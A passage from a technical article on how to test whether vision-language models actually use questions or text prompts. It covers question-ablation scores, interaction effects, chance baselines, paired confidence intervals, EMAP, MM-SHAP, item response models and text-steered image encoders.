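| Gemma-4-31B, reasoning | 64.1% | 51.8% | 24.1% | 80.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 47.7% | 24.0% | 78.7% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3% | 53.0% | 4.4% | 80.5% | 45.4% |
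| Gemma-4-31B, no reasoning | 56.5% | 39.5% | 11.8% | 76.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no reasoning | 45.3% | 40.0% | 19.0% | 77.6% | 51.7% |

Because of the rotation rule, guessing would earn only 0.38% on the multiple-choice items.

An overall score can hide this shortcut. Kołos and colleagues weight the three item types equally, and the overall score of Qwen3.5 with reasoning fell from 71.5% to 35.8% without the questions. Its multiple-choice score fell by only 10 points, which accounts for 3.3 of the 35.6 points lost overall. Most of the rest came from open-ended items, where a score of zero was almost inevitable. Evaluators should report the control results separately for each item type.

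Kołos and colleagues conclude that models can't solve the benchmark from the wording or the options alone. That is fair for the benchmark as a whole, but the models kept 70–88% of their multiple-choice scores without the question. They suggest that the right answers may fit the pictures better than the wrong options do, or that the wrong options may not be equally plausible.

They did not test the options alone, but the no-picture scores give a rough idea of the likely result. Qwen3.5 with reasoning scored 29.1% with the question and options, and would probably not have done better with only the options. If so, at least 26.9 points of its 56.0% came from the picture.

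The shortcut may have survived the review partly because the review limit was about 60%. If every item fell just below that limit, the benchmark's average could still be close to 60%, and all the no-question scores in the table are below the limit. Any weaker models among the 11 used for the review would also have lowered the success rate on items that the strongest models could solve.

The instructions for item writers may also have contributed. They call for closely matched decoys on easy questions but allow less subtle ones on hard questions. A model can then easily answer a hard question by matching the options to the picture, without using the knowledge the question is meant to test.

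Same-picture decoys would address this directly, but the automatic procedure would rarely find enough of them because PoVisLE averages only 2.12 questions per picture, and many of those have yes/no answers. The writers would have to look at each photograph and invent decoys that fit it. A stricter review could also use only the strongest available models and set the limit relative to chance accuracy instead of at a fixed 60%.

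Reasoning helped the models answer multiple-choice items without the question. It raised Qwen3.5's score from 40.0% to 56.0% and Gemma-4's from 39.5% to 51.8%. An audit that relies on models without reasoning could therefore miss many faulty items.

Some recent benchmarks include results from a run of this kind. Kołos and colleagues report them for each type of item, and Dong and colleagues report them for Ref-Adv. Madaan and colleagues urge benchmark authors and model developers to report picture-only, text-only and random scores next to the main result, which suggests that this was not yet standard practice. If a developer reports only one overall score, readers can't tell how much of it depended on the questions.

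### When the model works out the missing question

A model may also do well without the question because it can guess what the question was. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) studied this in *Artifacts or Abduction*, using a more detailed version of the options-alone run on text-only items. They gave four open language models a few solved examples and then only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter.

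The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. People wrote the right answers in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal which answer is right. Balepur and colleagues advise test authors to produce right and wrong answers in the same way.

They then tested several explanations for these scores, including that the models had memorised the test. They showed the models each question but made all four options identical, left them empty or removed them, so that a model could name the right letter only if it had seen the item before. Scores were about what a model would get by always choosing the most common letter, so simple memorisation was not the main cause.

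In the next test, the models judged each option separately. On two of the benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, they did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing the options as well as favouring certain answers.

Finally, the researchers split the task into two steps. The model first wrote a question to fit the four options, then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as showing the model only the options. When the researchers replaced the model's question with a random one from the test, accuracy was lower in 11 of 12 combinations, so the models made some use of the questions they had written.

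The researchers also compared LLaMA-2's questions with the originals on ARC, a set of school science questions. They examined 50 items where the two-step method gave the right answer. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the model's question, and 18 of those 43 questions had the same meaning as the original. Among 50 items where the method gave a wrong answer, none of the answerable questions matched the original in meaning.

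Guessing the missing question only partly explains how models pick the right answer from the options alone. The items they got right by first guessing the question and then answering it overlapped only moderately with those they got right directly from the options. But newer models seem to be better at guessing the question. In the later study by Balepur and colleagues, when reasoning models guessed at a question on MMLU, the guess matched the original in 77% of the cases they got right and 13% of those they got wrong.

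A picture should make it easier to infer the missing question, as in the item with Wyoming highlighted on a map. Inferring that question and answering "Cheyenne" demonstrates more ability than picking "purple" by elimination. Both count as correct answers without the question, so the score on this control alone can't distinguish them.

An evaluator can adapt the two-step test by giving the model the picture and options, asking it to write the missing question, and having a person compare the result with the original. If the model picks the right answer but writes the wrong question, the decoys probably made the answer easy to pick out. A matching question is harder to interpret, because the model may have found the answer first and written a question to fit it. For example, if purple is the only listed colour that appears in the street, the model can pick purple and then easily guess that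 the question was "What colour is the bus?"

Changing the decoys helps to show why the model chose purple. If it stops choosing purple when the other options become grey, green and white, it was probably relying on the fact that the original decoys were absent from the image. If it still chooses purple, it may be guessing that the question is about the most prominent object. Repeating the test with items about less prominent objects, such as the van, would show whether the model relies only on that guess.

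## Turning the scores into an estimate of question use

An evaluator who has run a benchmark under all four conditions has four scores to combine. Write S(v, q) for the score with the picture and the question, S(v) for the picture without the question, S(q) for the question without the picture and S(0) for neither. Any answer options stay in place throughout. The question effect is

S(v, q) − S(v),

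the number of points the question adds when the model already has the picture. The interaction is

S(v, q) − S(v) − S(q) + S(0).

The interaction equals [S(v, q) − S(v)] − [S(q) − S(0)], which is the number of points the question adds with the picture minus the number it adds without the picture. If the question adds the same number of points either way, the interaction is zero.

The table shows both formulas applied to Visual7W, where Chao and colleagues trained a separate network for each condition. They did not test people on the options alone, so the second row is based on an assumed human score of 25% in that condition.

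| Who and which decoys | Question effect | Points the question adds without the picture | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, original decoys | 65.7 − 62.4 = 3.3 | 58.2 − 52.9 = 5.3 | −2.0 |
| People, original decoys | 88.4 − 75.3 = 13.1 | 36.4 − 25.0 = 11.4 | 1.7 |
| Network, same-picture decoys | 84.1 − 27.3 = 56.8 | 84.1 − 27.0 = 57.1 | −0.3 |
| Network, similar-question decoys | 57.6 − 55.0 = 2.6 | 40.7 − 34.1 = 6.6 | −4.0 |
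| Network, both kinds of decoy | 52.0 − 23.6 = 28.4 | 37.8 − 17.7 = 20.1 | 8.3 |

With same-picture decoys, the question raises the score by 56.8 points, but the interaction is almost zero because the gain is about the same with or without the picture. A large question effect therefore doesn't show that a benchmark requires both inputs.

### Why a small or negative interaction proves little

People's interaction on Visual7W is only 1.7 points, although they presumably read each question and then looked for the answer in the photograph. The interaction can be small or negative for several reasons, even when a person or model combines the two inputs.

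One cause of a negative interaction between image and question is that accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a model scores 25% with neither the image nor the question and 80% with either one alone. Even a perfect score with both would give an interaction of 100 − 80 − 80 + 25 = −35 points.

Redundancy has the same effect on single items. A model that knows the state capitals can answer the Wyoming item from the highlighted map alone or from the question alone. If it is right with either input and with both, but wrong with neither, the interaction for that item is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The model may still have checked the map against the question when it had both.

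The sign can also depend on the scale. Suppose the four scores are 50% with neither input, 80% with the picture, 80% with the question and 95% with both. In percentage points, the interaction is 95 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −15. The odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) are 1, 4, 4 and 19. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians often use for proportions, the interaction is

ln 19 − ln 4 − ln 4 + ln 1 ≈ 0.17,

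which is positive. Neither scale is the correct one, so an evaluator should choose one before looking at the results and report all four scores.

Leaving out one run can make it impossible to know even the sign of the interaction. On the multiple-choice items of Kołos and colleagues, Qwen3.5 with reasoning scored 65.9% with both the question and the picture, 56.0% without the question and 29.1% without the picture. They did not test the model with the options alone. If that score were 0.4%, the interaction would be about −19 points, and if it were 29.1%, about +10. Their yes/no items are easier to interpret, because a model with neither input should score about 50%. On that assumption, the interaction is 83.9 − 51.5 − 54.2 + 50 = 28.2 points, most of the 33.9 points that the model scored above chance.

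### Chance depends on the scoring rule

A question effect of 10 points means more for a model that scores 35% than for one that scores 95%. If c is the chance level, the share of the above-chance score that remains without the question is

K = (S(v) − c) / (S(v, q) − c).

On Visual7W with the original decoys, K is 37.4/40.7 = 92% for the network and 50.3/63.4 = 79% for people. The formula becomes unstable when the full score is close to chance, and its result is accurate only if c is accurate.

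For a single pass over k options, c is 1/k. It is much lower under the rotation rule that Kołos and colleagues use, which *MMBench* (2023) introduced for vision-language models. A model that guesses independently on each pass gets all k rotations right with probability (1/k)ᵏ. The test takes fewer than k times as many runs because an evaluator can stop after the first wrong answer.

| Options | Guessing, single pass | Guessing, every rotation |
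|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.39% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.03% |

This kind of guessing scores 0.38% on the Polish benchmark's multiple-choice items. Using 25% as the baseline would make a no-question score of 40% look 15 points above chance, when it is nearly 40 points above.

But an uninformed model may not guess afresh each time. It may pick the same option in every rotation for an irrelevant reason, such as the option's length, and would then be right on about one in k items, or 25% of the time with four options. Without the pictures, GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4 with reasoning both scored about 24% on the Polish multiple-choice items, which have a little over four options on average. Arbitrary but consistent choices could produce such a score, even though it is far above 0.38%. They could not easily produce the 39.5–56.0% that the models scored without the questions.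 Both baselines are therefore worth reporting.

Rotation also magnifies differences between conditions. If a model is right on 90% of passes with the question and 80% without it, and its errors are independent, it gets 0.9⁴ = 66% of four-option items right in every rotation with the question and 0.8⁴ = 41% without it. The 10-point effect becomes a 25-point effect, so question effects are comparable only under the same scoring rule.

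### Counting the items that changed

Each item appears in both runs, so the evaluator can count how many results changed. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items.

| | Right without the question | Wrong without the question |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the question | 680 | 120 |
| Wrong with the question | 60 | 140 |

Write A for the 120 items that the model got right only with the question, B for the 60 it got right only without it, and n for the number of items. The question effect is (A − B)/n = 6 points, and an approximate 95% interval is

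(A − B)/n ± 1.96 × √(A + B − (A − B)²/n) / n.

Here the square root is √176.4 ≈ 13.3, so the interval is 6 ± 2.6, or 3.4 to 8.6 points. An evaluator who had only the two averages, 80% and 74%, might treat the runs as if they used different items and get an unnecessarily wide interval of 2.3 to 9.7 points.

The counts also show changes that cancel out in the averages. If A and B were both 90, the question effect would be zero even though 180 results had changed. The question might help on some items and mislead the model on others, or the model's answers might simply vary from run to run. If about 180 results also change between two runs with the true question, the control gives no evidence of anything beyond that ordinary variation.

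Readers can't calculate the confidence interval for a drop in score without the results for each item. Claude Sonnet 5's multiple-choice score on the Polish benchmark fell by 8.2 points without the questions, a net loss of 53 correct answers out of 643. If 53 answers went from right to wrong and no others changed, the interval would be about 6.1 to 10.4 points. The published averages are also consistent with as many as 551 answers changing between right and wrong, which would give an interval of about 1.1 to 15.4 points.

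Zhang and colleagues do publish paired counts for two methods of labelling the same 1,000 MMMU items. One method was right and the other wrong on 129 items, and the reverse was true on 68. The formula gives a difference of 6.1 points with an interval of 3.4 to 8.8. They report 3.5 to 8.9 from a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the items.

Both calculations treat items as independent, but items that share a picture often aren't. A model that misreads a photograph may fail every question about it. Kołos and colleagues therefore bootstrap their overall scores by picture, so all the questions about a photograph enter or leave a resample together. An evaluator can bootstrap the question effect the same way, keeping both results for each item with its picture.

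### When there is no significant drop

A non-significant drop may only mean that the test was too small. Suppose that on a 50-item test, a model gets five items right only with the question and two only without it. The effect is again 6 points, but the interval is about −4 to 16. The result is compatible with no effect and with a large one, so it doesn't show that the model ignores the question.

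Claiming that the question has little effect on the average score requires an equivalence test. Before running the control, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest effect that would still be too small to matter. The evaluator then usually computes a 90% interval, replacing 1.96 with 1.645 in the formula, and concludes equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero. With A and B both 90 on 1,000 items, the interval is −2.2 to 2.2 points, which passes with a margin of 3 points but fails with a margin of 2. Passing would show that the average score hardly depends on the question, but not that the model ignores the question, because 180 results changed.

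The margin within which a question effect counts as negligible should depend on how people will use the benchmark. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 differ by 0.4 points overall on the Polish benchmark, so if readers will rank models on gaps that small, a 3-point question effect is not negligible. A margin chosen after seeing the results cannot show that the effect is negligible, because the evaluator can always pick one wide enough to include it.

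The margin also determines how many items the test needs. If a share d of the results changes, the interval can fit inside a margin m only when

n > d × (1.645/m)²,

even if gains and losses cancel exactly. With 18% of results changing, a 3-point margin requires at least 542 items and a 1-point margin about 4,900. A realistic test needs more, because gains and losses rarely cancel exactly.

### The perceptual score

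Four other approaches measure a model's use of its inputs in more detail. The simplest is a rescaled question effect. In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) randomly swap one input of each test item five times, then subtract the trained model's average accuracy after the swaps from its original accuracy. The method assumes that swapping the question removes the original question's information without biasing the model towards any answer.

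For comparisons between tasks, the drop in accuracy is divided by the gap between 100% and the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. For comparisons between models on one task, each model's drop is divided by its own accuracy. The table shows the question scores of LXMERT, an early vision-language model, on VQA 2.0.

| Type of question | True question | Swapped question | Drop in points | Most common answer | Drop, scaled by task | Drop, scaled by model |
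|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 85.3% | 63.8% | 21.5 | 49.5% | 42.5% | 25.2% |
| Other (not yes/no or number) | 60.9% | 3.5% | 57.4 | 3.5% | 59.5% | 94.3% |
| All | 69.0% | 27.4% | 41.6 | 31.4% | 60.6% | 60.3% |

The value in the last column is almost four times as high for the "other" items as for the yes/no items, largely because their chance levels differ. Even if swapping had reduced yes/no accuracy to 49.5%, the value for those items would be only 42%. Dividing the drop by the model's original lead over always giving the most common answer, which gives 1 − K, avoids this problem. By that measure, LXMERT lost 60% of its above-baseline score on the yes/no items and all of it on the "other" items.

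The method's clearest finding about questions comes from SocialIQ, a test in which a model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a video is correct. Swapping the questions lowered the accuracy of two models by only 0.5 and 2.2 points. Gat and colleagues found that correct answers tended to be positive in tone and wrong ones negative. A ready-made sentiment classifier, given only the answers and not trained on SocialIQ, scored 66.7%, while the better of the two models scored 67.4% with all its inputs.

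*SHAPE* (2022) objects that the average can hide opposing effects, depending on whether the replacement question comes from an item with the same answer or a different one. For the bus item, a question about a purple flower might still lead the model to "purple", while a question about grass would lead it away from that answer. Reporting the two kinds of swap separately would show both effects.

### EMAP

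A model can use both inputs without combining them. It might, for instance, give "purple" some credit because the question asks for a colour and more because the picture contains purple, then add the two. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, test how well a model would do if it could only add. Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection), has five steps:

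1. Pair every text in the test set with every picture, so that N items give N² pairs, and record the model's score for each possible answer.
2. For each text, average the scores over all pictures.
3. For each picture, average the scores over all texts.
4. For each original item, add its text average and its picture average and subtract the average of all the scores.
5. Choose the answer with the highest new score, and compare the accuracy with the model's original accuracy.

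Hessel and Lee give an example with three items and a single yes/no score, where a positive number means "yes".

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Picture average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 overall |

The first item pairs text 1 with picture 1. Its new score is −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8, and its original score was −1.3. The other two scores change from 3.0 to 2.1 and from 0.7 to 0.5. None of the scores changes sign, so adding would have produced the same three answers.

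The word-matching program from the sleeping-dog example gives the opposite result. If it scores +1 when the noun matches the picture and −1 when it doesn't, every average is zero. Every new score is then also zero, and the answers become guesses. EMAP correctly detects that the program combines its inputs but can't show that it reads only the nouns.

On VQA 2.0, EMAP reduced LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%, so the model's answers depend heavily on combining the picture and the question. Hessel and Lee also tested seven tasks that weren't designed to require both inputs, such as judging the sentiment of tweets with pictures. On six of them, EMAP scored about the same as the best model that could combine inputs, and the two gave the same answer more than 95% of the time.

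A model can rely on the text even when its score doesn't change. On one of those tasks, judging the intent behind Instagram posts, the best model had an AUC of 91.3, compared with 91.1 for its EMAP version and 89.9 for a text-only model. The text supplied nearly all the useful information, but the model gained almost nothing from combining it with the picture.

An additive model can also reproduce some rules that seem to require combining the question with the picture. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only if the question mentions a bus and the picture contains one. A model can give one point for each, subtract 1.5 and answer "yes" when the total is positive. With one yes/no feature in the text and one in the picture, there are 16 possible rules, and an additive model can fit 14 of them. With three features in each, Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random rules and found none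 that an additive model could fit perfectly.

The method assumes that every item has the same list of possible answers and that the model scores each answer. It therefore does not suit ordinary multiple-choice items, where option A means something different in each item, or chat models that return only text. It also requires running the model on every image paired with every question, which takes 250,000 runs for 500 items. For VQA 2.0, Hessel and Lee averaged over 15 random samples of 500 items.

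### MM-SHAP

Accuracy changes only when an answer goes from right to wrong or back. If a bus is purple and the model answers "grey" with the question and "green" without it, both answers are wrong, so the item adds nothing to the question effect even though the question changed the answer. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) therefore measures changes in the model's output, whether or not the output is correct.

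Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a team's result among its members. Here the members are the picture and the question. Suppose a model gives "purple" a probability of 25% with both masked, 80% with only the picture, 40% with only the question and 90% with both. The question adds 15 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 12.5. The picture adds 55 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its value is 52.5. Together they account for the full rise of 65 points, and the question's share is 12.5/65, or about 19%.

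MM-SHAP does this for every text token and every patch of the picture. It replaces hidden words with a mask marker and sets hidden patches to zero. Trying every combination of p tokens and patches would take 2ᵖ runs, so the method samples 2p + 1 combinations, about 81 when p is 40. If φⱼ is the Shapley value of token or patch j, the text share is

T = (sum of |φⱼ| over text tokens) / (sum of |φⱼ| over text tokens and picture patches).

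The vertical bars remove minus signs, so a word counts as used even if it makes the model less confident. To estimate question use in a multiple-choice item, an evaluator would need to add up the scores for the question's tokens separately from those for the options and instructions.

On VQA 2.0, LXMERT's MM-SHAP text share was 51.5%, nearly an even split between text and image. When Parcalabescu and Frank deleted each input in turn, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 31% without the image and to 8% without the question. They explain that the question indicates what type of answer to give, so the drop in accuracy without it reflects the task more than the model.

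Gat and colleagues measured 27.4% for the same model with swapped questions, far above the 8% with deleted ones. Full accuracy was 69.0% in the swapped-question test and 72.5% in the deleted-question test, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. A likely reason is that a swapped yes/no question still leads the model to answer "yes" or "no", which is often right by chance. An evaluator who used only deleted questions would have reported a question effect of about 64 points instead of about 42.

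The text share also has a weakness, because it can be high even when the text doesn't change the model's decision. Parcalabescu and Frank asked a version of another model, ALBEF, whether captions matched pictures. It scored 99.9% on matching pairs and 0% on mismatched ones, so it gave practically the same answer every time. MM-SHAP still assigned 64.1% of the contributions to the text, because the words changed the model's probability.

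The share is also relative, so a model that barely responds to either input can score the same as one that responds strongly to both. Masked words and blank patches are also unfamiliar inputs. The paper tested older models that judge or classify pairs. It did not test models that write their answers, which it left for later work.

### Item-response models

Test designers have long separated how able a person is from how hard a question is. Item response theory does this by estimating the probability of a right answer as

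P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) extends this to pictures and text with M3IRT, which splits each model's ability and each item's properties into a base component, one for the picture, one for the text and one for the two together.

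Zhang and colleagues use the same four components and activate them according to what the model receives. The base component is always active, the picture and text components are active when the model has that input, and the joint component is active only when it has both. An illustrative item might have these values for an average model:

| Input | Sum inside σ | Probability of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
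| Neither | −1.1 | 25% |
| Picture only | −1.1 + 1.1 = 0 | 50% |
| Question only | −1.1 + 0.3 = −0.8 | 31% |
| Both | −1.1 + 1.1 + 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8 | 86% |

The joint component, 1.5, equals the interaction on the log-odds scale. The method improves on computing it directly because it uses results from many models and items to estimate each value. It assumes that these four components describe every model and item well, and its estimates still depend on which models were tested. If all of them read diagrams poorly, an item can seem to require something it doesn't.

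Zhang and colleagues' own method, SRCoD (structure-response co-calibrated diagnosis), adds information from the items themselves. A separate estimator uses an item's picture, text and correct answer to estimate how much of the evidence for the answer is available from either input alone, only from the picture, only from the text or only from the two combined. SRCoD then adjusts these starting estimates to fit the models' actual answers, giving clear estimates more weight than ambiguous ones.

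It then computes the four probabilities in the table above for an average model. Write p₀, pᵥ, p_q and p_vq for neither input, the picture, the question and both. Four differences decide the item's label:

| Label | Difference | Illustrative item |
|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough | min(pᵥ, p_q) − p₀ | 0.06 |
| Mainly the picture | pᵥ − max(p_q, p₀) | 0.19 |
| Mainly the text | p_q − max(pᵥ, p₀) | −0.19 |
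| Both inputs needed | p_vq − max(pᵥ, p_q) | 0.36 |

The largest difference is the last, so SRCoD would label this item as needing both inputs.

### Labelling single items

To check such labels, Zhang and colleagues collected human answers to 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. For each item, five people saw the picture and options, and five saw the question and options. The picture or the question counted as sufficient if at least three of the five people who saw it answered correctly. If neither was sufficient, they labelled the item as needing both, since people had already solved it with the picture, question and options together. The table shows how often each method's label matched the one from the human answers. The methods that relied on model responses used those of 14 models.

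| Method | ScienceQA | MMMU | SEED-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 25.1% | 24.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Item content alone | 46.4% | 26.5% | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| Raw score gaps | 35.3% | 50.3% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| M3IRT | 57.0% | 48.6% | 61.8% | 55.8% |
| SRCoD | 60.7% | 54.8% | 68.5% | 61.3% |

Labels based on raw score gaps between the four conditions disagreed with the human labels on more than half of the items. SRCoD did much better but still disagreed on almost four items in ten. Some of those disagreements may come from errors in the human labels, since annotators agreed only moderately when they had just one input. Models can also need different evidence than people do, so a label may be right for the models even when it doesn't match the human one.

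Raw gaps are unreliable for single items partly because each gap is based on so few answers. With 14 models, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, and a gap is the difference between two such rates. The errors largely average out over a thousand items, so a question effect can still be precise for a whole benchmark.

Luck is an even bigger problem with a single model. Suppose 1,000 four-option items all need their questions, and a model guesses whenever it has none. An evaluator who deletes every item the model answers correctly without the question will lose about 250 good items. Requiring a correct answer in every rotation of the options cuts this to about four if the model guesses afresh each time, but leaves it near 250 if the model picks the same arbitrary answer wherever it appears. Using several models that tend to pick different answers helps with this,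 and testing each item with several swapped questions shows whether a correct answer depended on one particular replacement.

Even then, an evaluator should have a reviewer check an item with a high no-question score before deleting it, because the models may have inferred the question, as they could with the map of Wyoming.

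## Finding out whether an improvement comes from the text

Some developers add a text input to the visual encoder so that the question can influence what the encoder extracts from the image. If the new system scores higher than the old one, query ablation can help show whether the question caused the improvement, but only if the evaluator runs the ablation on both systems.

### Two systems under three prompts

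The evaluator tests the old and new systems on the same items, each with the true question, a blank prompt and an irrelevant prompt that has about as many tokens as the true question. The pictures, answer options, scoring rule and computing budget stay the same throughout. For each type of prompt, the gain is the new system's score minus the old system's. The scores below are invented, for one old system and two possible replacements, A and B.

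| Prompt | Old system | System A | Gain of A | System B | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True question | 70% | 76% | 6 points | 76% | 6 points |
| Blank | 45% | 51% | 6 points | 46% | 1 point |
| Irrelevant | 42% | 48% | 6 points | 43% | 1 point |

A is 6 points better than the old system even when the question is about something else, so its improvement doesn't depend on reading the question. B's gain falls from 6 points to 1, so about 5 of its 6 points do depend on the question. In general, the part of a gain that depends on the text is

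[new(true) − old(true)] − [new(control) − old(control)].

The new system, A, and the old system both lose 28 points when the question is replaced, because both have a language model that reads the question. Testing only A would be misleading, because its drop would look like good evidence for the new text input.

When a model gives the question to both its visual encoder and its language model, the evaluator can replace the encoder's copy with blank or irrelevant text and leave the language model's copy unchanged. The items remain answerable because the language model still has the true question. If the score stays at 76%, it did not depend on giving the question to the visual encoder.

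This comparison combines four scores, so it is noisier than a single gain. Paired intervals still work if the evaluator calculates the difference in gains for each item, but matching the precision of a single gain takes about twice as many items when the two gains vary independently.

### Other possible sources of the gain

| Possible source | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Extra parameters | Train a copy of the new system with irrelevant text throughout, so the added layers are there but the question is not |
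| More training | Train the old system for as long, on the same pictures and labels |
| Longer input | Use a control prompt with as many tokens as the true one |
| Averaging over several prompts | Give the old system as many prompts, with filler in place of the information |

Giving the trained network an irrelevant prompt at test time keeps the parameters, training and input length the same, but it doesn't show that the text was necessary for the gain. B may have learned to rely on the question and do badly with a wrong one, even if the same network trained without questions would also have reached 76%. Only the retrained copy in the table's first row can show whether it would have.

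### Random words in place of descriptions

Averaging over prompts turned out to matter in a well-known case. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, can classify a photograph by comparing it with a sentence such as "A photo of a waffle." for every class. Menon and Vondrick improved its accuracy by having GPT-3 write several descriptions of each class, such as "a round shape", and adding each one to the class name. With n descriptions d₁, …, dₙ, the score of a class is the average

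(1/n) × the sum over i of similarity(picture, class name + dᵢ).

The natural explanation was that the descriptions told CLIP what to look for. Roth, Kim and colleagues tested this explanation in *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) by replacing the descriptions with random words ("foot loud") and strings of random characters, 30 per class. The table shows average accuracy over eight datasets.

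| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of that class | 58.56% |
| One random set of GPT-3 descriptions, the same for every class | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.03% |

The gain over plain CLIP was 1.22 points with real descriptions and 1.23 with random text, the same pattern as system A. With two other versions of CLIP, real descriptions beat random text by 0.2 and 0.6 points, so they may help a little.

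Roth and colleagues concluded that most of the gain came from averaging, which makes the result depend less on any single wording. When they used only the best-matching description instead of averaging, accuracy across eleven datasets was 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP's 55.01%. But the choice of texts to average also matters. Averaging over thirty handwritten templates, such as "A tattoo of a waffle.", raised accuracy to only 55.58%, compared with 56.31% for random text.

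In the last row of the table, descriptions of the wrong class lowered accuracy by 3.5 points compared with the right ones, so CLIP clearly responds to what the descriptions mean. An evaluator who had used only this control could have credited the right descriptions with the whole difference. But wrong descriptions can also do harm, and the random words showed that the right ones added almost nothing, perhaps because the word "waffle" already conveys the shape.

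Roth and colleagues also tried adding one general category to the prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle." This raised CLIP's average accuracy to 58.96% with a single prompt, so averaging over several prompts can't be the reason. They then swapped the categories between datasets. On photographs of food and of pets, the right category worked best, as one would expect if its meaning mattered. On satellite pictures, "land use" raised accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%, but the irrelevant word "food" raised it nearly as much, to 47.8%.

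### Later tests of the descriptions

In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) used the class name in only one prompt, so that there were no variants of the name to average over. The other prompts contained only descriptions, such as "crispy brown crust" for apple pie. GPT-3's descriptions then added about 0.1 points to CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and on a dataset of birds, even with the most favourable weighting of name and descriptions.

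Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.6% on ImageNet and from 51.7% to 53.8% on the birds when the researchers chose, for each class, five descriptions that matched labelled pictures of that class better than pictures of similar classes. They conclude that descriptions do help if someone selects them well. However, the labelled pictures also add information that plain CLIP does not have. On a dataset of flowers, the same selection raised accuracy from 62.8% to 67.1% with descriptions written to contrast similar classes, and to 66.1% with a pool the paper labels "random". Most of that gain therefore seems to come from the selection.

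In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on ImageNet with and without the class name. It was 55.3% with the name alone, 59.5% with the name and descriptions, and 15.5% with the descriptions alone. Using labelled images to choose from the same pool of descriptions raised accuracy without the name to 19.4%, but made almost no difference when the name was present.

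The 15.5% is well above the 0.1% that guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes would score, so the descriptions carry some visual evidence, though Gare and colleagues take the result as a sign that they carry little. A claimed improvement depends on what the descriptions add to the class name, which is a separate question from how well they do alone.

Roth and colleagues proposed their random text as a sanity check for later methods, and some researchers now include it among their baselines, as in *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026). In *[CLS] and [EOS] Tokens are not Enough for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), researchers replaced a short, fixed template with descriptions from GPT-5.4. Overall performance was similar, but they credit improvements on several datasets to the added meaning. This comparison can't establish that meaning caused the improvements,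 because the descriptions also change the length and wording of the input.

### An image encoder steered by text

A much larger gain passed a similar test. *Steerable Visual Representations* (Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) added a text input to DINOv2, an image encoder trained only on pictures. DINOv2's summary of a picture mostly reflects whatever is most prominent in it, such as a cat on a sofa. The new system, SteerViT, is meant to shift that summary towards something else, such as the remote control next to the cat.

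The text enters in three steps:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and a small network converts these vectors to the width of DINOv2's patch vectors.
2. In every other block of DINOv2, an added layer compares each picture patch with each text token and forms a weighted mix of the token vectors for that patch.
3. A gate controls how much of this mix the layer adds to the patch.

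If z is the patch vector and c the mix of token vectors, the new patch vector is

z + tanh(α) × c,

where α is a number that each added layer learns. It starts at zero, and tanh(0) = 0, so SteerViT begins as an exact copy of DINOv2. Training changes only the 21 million added parameters, using 2.28 million pairs of a picture and a description. The task is to mark the patches that show the described object.

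For the main test, Ruthardt and colleagues took 100 photographs of each of six kinds of scene and used an image editor to add one of five objects at a time, giving 500 pictures per kind of scene. Given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, for example, the system has to find another picture with a fruit bowl among 495 pictures of other kitchens. A random guess is right 20% of the time. The system processes all the pictures with the same short text, which describes the fruit bowl or, in the control run, one of the other objects. The table gives averages over the six kinds of scene.

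| Model | Right object named | Wrong object named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (takes no text) | 43.7% | 43.7% | 0 |
| CLIP | 44.2% | 44.1% | 0.1 |
| InternVL3-1B | 47.0% | 39.4% | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 64.9% | 41.3% | 23.6 |
| SAM3 | 93.3% | 28.3% | 65.0 |
| SteerViT | 96.0% | 47.7% | 48.3 |

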